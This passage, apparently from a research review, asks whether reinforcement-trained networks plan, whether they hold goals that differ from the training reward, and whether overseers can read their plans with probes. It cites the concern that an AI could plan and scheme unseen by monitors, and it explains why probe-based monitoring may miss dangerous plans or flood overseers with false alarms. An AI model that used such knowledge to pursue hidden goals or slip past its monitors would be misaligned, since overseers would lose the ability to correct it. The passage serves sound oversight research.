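Whether planning is more compact depends on the task. For the two-step task, a list of responses needs only two entries, one for each good state, and no planner could be much smaller. In a fixed maze with 16 places, a list of first moves for every start and goal has 240 entries, while a transition model, which lists where each of four moves leads from each place, has only 64. The planner also needs a search procedure, which adds to its size, but the list of first moves grows with the square of the number of places, while the transition model grows only in proportion to that number. With 100 places, the list has 9,900 entries and the model has 400. When every place has its own reward at every step, a list of responses is infeasible.

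Agents can also learn methods that fall between planning and memorising, such as the Sokoban network's local rules for extending routes or the successor representation. The pressure towards compact solutions may therefore produce only a local rule that works well enough. A planner whose rules are easy to write down can also require a lot of computation. The maze networks needed about 300 units to solve the task with varied rewards, so a small network may not have enough units to implement such a planner.

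The third premise has the weakest support. In the maze with changing but static goals, the transition model was smaller than the list of first moves, but the trained networks did not reliably represent their future path. Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned different strategies under identical conditions, and Leela's network kept both look-ahead and a competing preference for safe moves. Training keeps whatever improves the current network's score, which can leave a mixture of methods.

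Together, the premises suggest that planning is likely when the task requires a network to combine many facts that vary independently, when the same transition rules apply everywhere, and when the network has enough units and rounds to use them. They do not imply that reward training normally produces planning. Neither does the theorem of Richens and colleagues, since a policy can encode a model without using it to plan.

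### Plans, goals and long horizons

Discussions of learned optimisation often treat three separate claims as one: that an agent plans, that it has a goal of its own, and that it can plan far ahead in unfamiliar surroundings. The four checks test the first, and the Sokoban network largely passes them, although nobody has tested it with new rules of movement.

For the second claim, researchers would have to find a part of the network that determines which outcomes it plans for. Changing that part once should make the agent plan competently for a different outcome from many starting points. Editing a route does not test this, because it changes only how the agent reaches its destination. The closest attempt in Sokoban was to edit which target the agent would fill next, and those edits rarely worked. In the maze networks, an experimenter can redirect the plan by changing the reward input, but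 the designers built that input, so this does not reveal a goal stored inside the network.

Evidence that an agent plans does not establish whether its goal matches the training reward. Suppose every target square in training were red and nothing else were. An agent that pushes boxes onto targets would earn the same reward as one that pushes them onto red squares. A test level with a blue target and a red square that is not a target would distinguish the two. But an agent following a simple habit could also choose the red square, so that choice would not be evidence of planning. The danger that Hubinger and co-workers describe is greatest when an agent has the wrong goal and plans well enough to pursue it in new situations.

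An action that loses reward does not by itself show that an agent has a different goal. Leela's network sometimes rejects a winning move, but Sandmann and colleagues could explain most of these cases by a general preference for safety. An agent with a different goal should consistently choose actions that lead to some other outcome, even when reaching it requires unfamiliar steps.

The third claim combines plan length with novelty, which are better tested separately. A larger Sokoban board, where the network's routes tended to fade, makes plans longer but keeps the rules the same. A small board where pushed boxes slide would test novelty without extra length. To test length, researchers would need to change a consequence many steps away, leave everything nearby the same, and check whether the first action changes for the right reason. The blocked-corridor tests in Sokoban did this over distances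 of up to 14 squares.

### Reading a plan before the agent carries it out

Hanna and Ameisen note that a model that plans without writing out its plan could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. Being able to read such plans would help those monitors. For example, a supervisor using the box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues could often stop the Sokoban agent before it pushed a box into a corner where it would be stuck.

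The supervisor would first need to know what to look for. The directions in which boxes are pushed were a natural guess in Sokoban, but the foraging agent has no such obvious unit of planning. For a rare and dangerous plan, there might be few or no examples to train a probe on.

A decoded plan could also fail to predict what the agent does, as the unused rhymes and Leela's rejected winning moves show. An overseer should therefore test a probe by intervention and include cases where the decoded plan conflicts with the agent's habits.

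An agent's planned route also does not reveal its goal. In the example with red targets, an agent that seeks targets and one that seeks red squares would form the same plan on every training level. An overseer who read the plan would know the next few moves in advance, but would need a level where the two goals lead to different places to tell which one the agent had learned.

Even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms when harmful plans are rare. Suppose an agent forms a harmful plan in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and a probe detects 99% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 episodes, it would raise about 101 alarms, of which about one would be real. The probe could still be useful if a person can check each alarm before the agent acts. Automatically shutting the agent down at every alarm would interrupt about a hundred harmless episodes for each harmful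 one.
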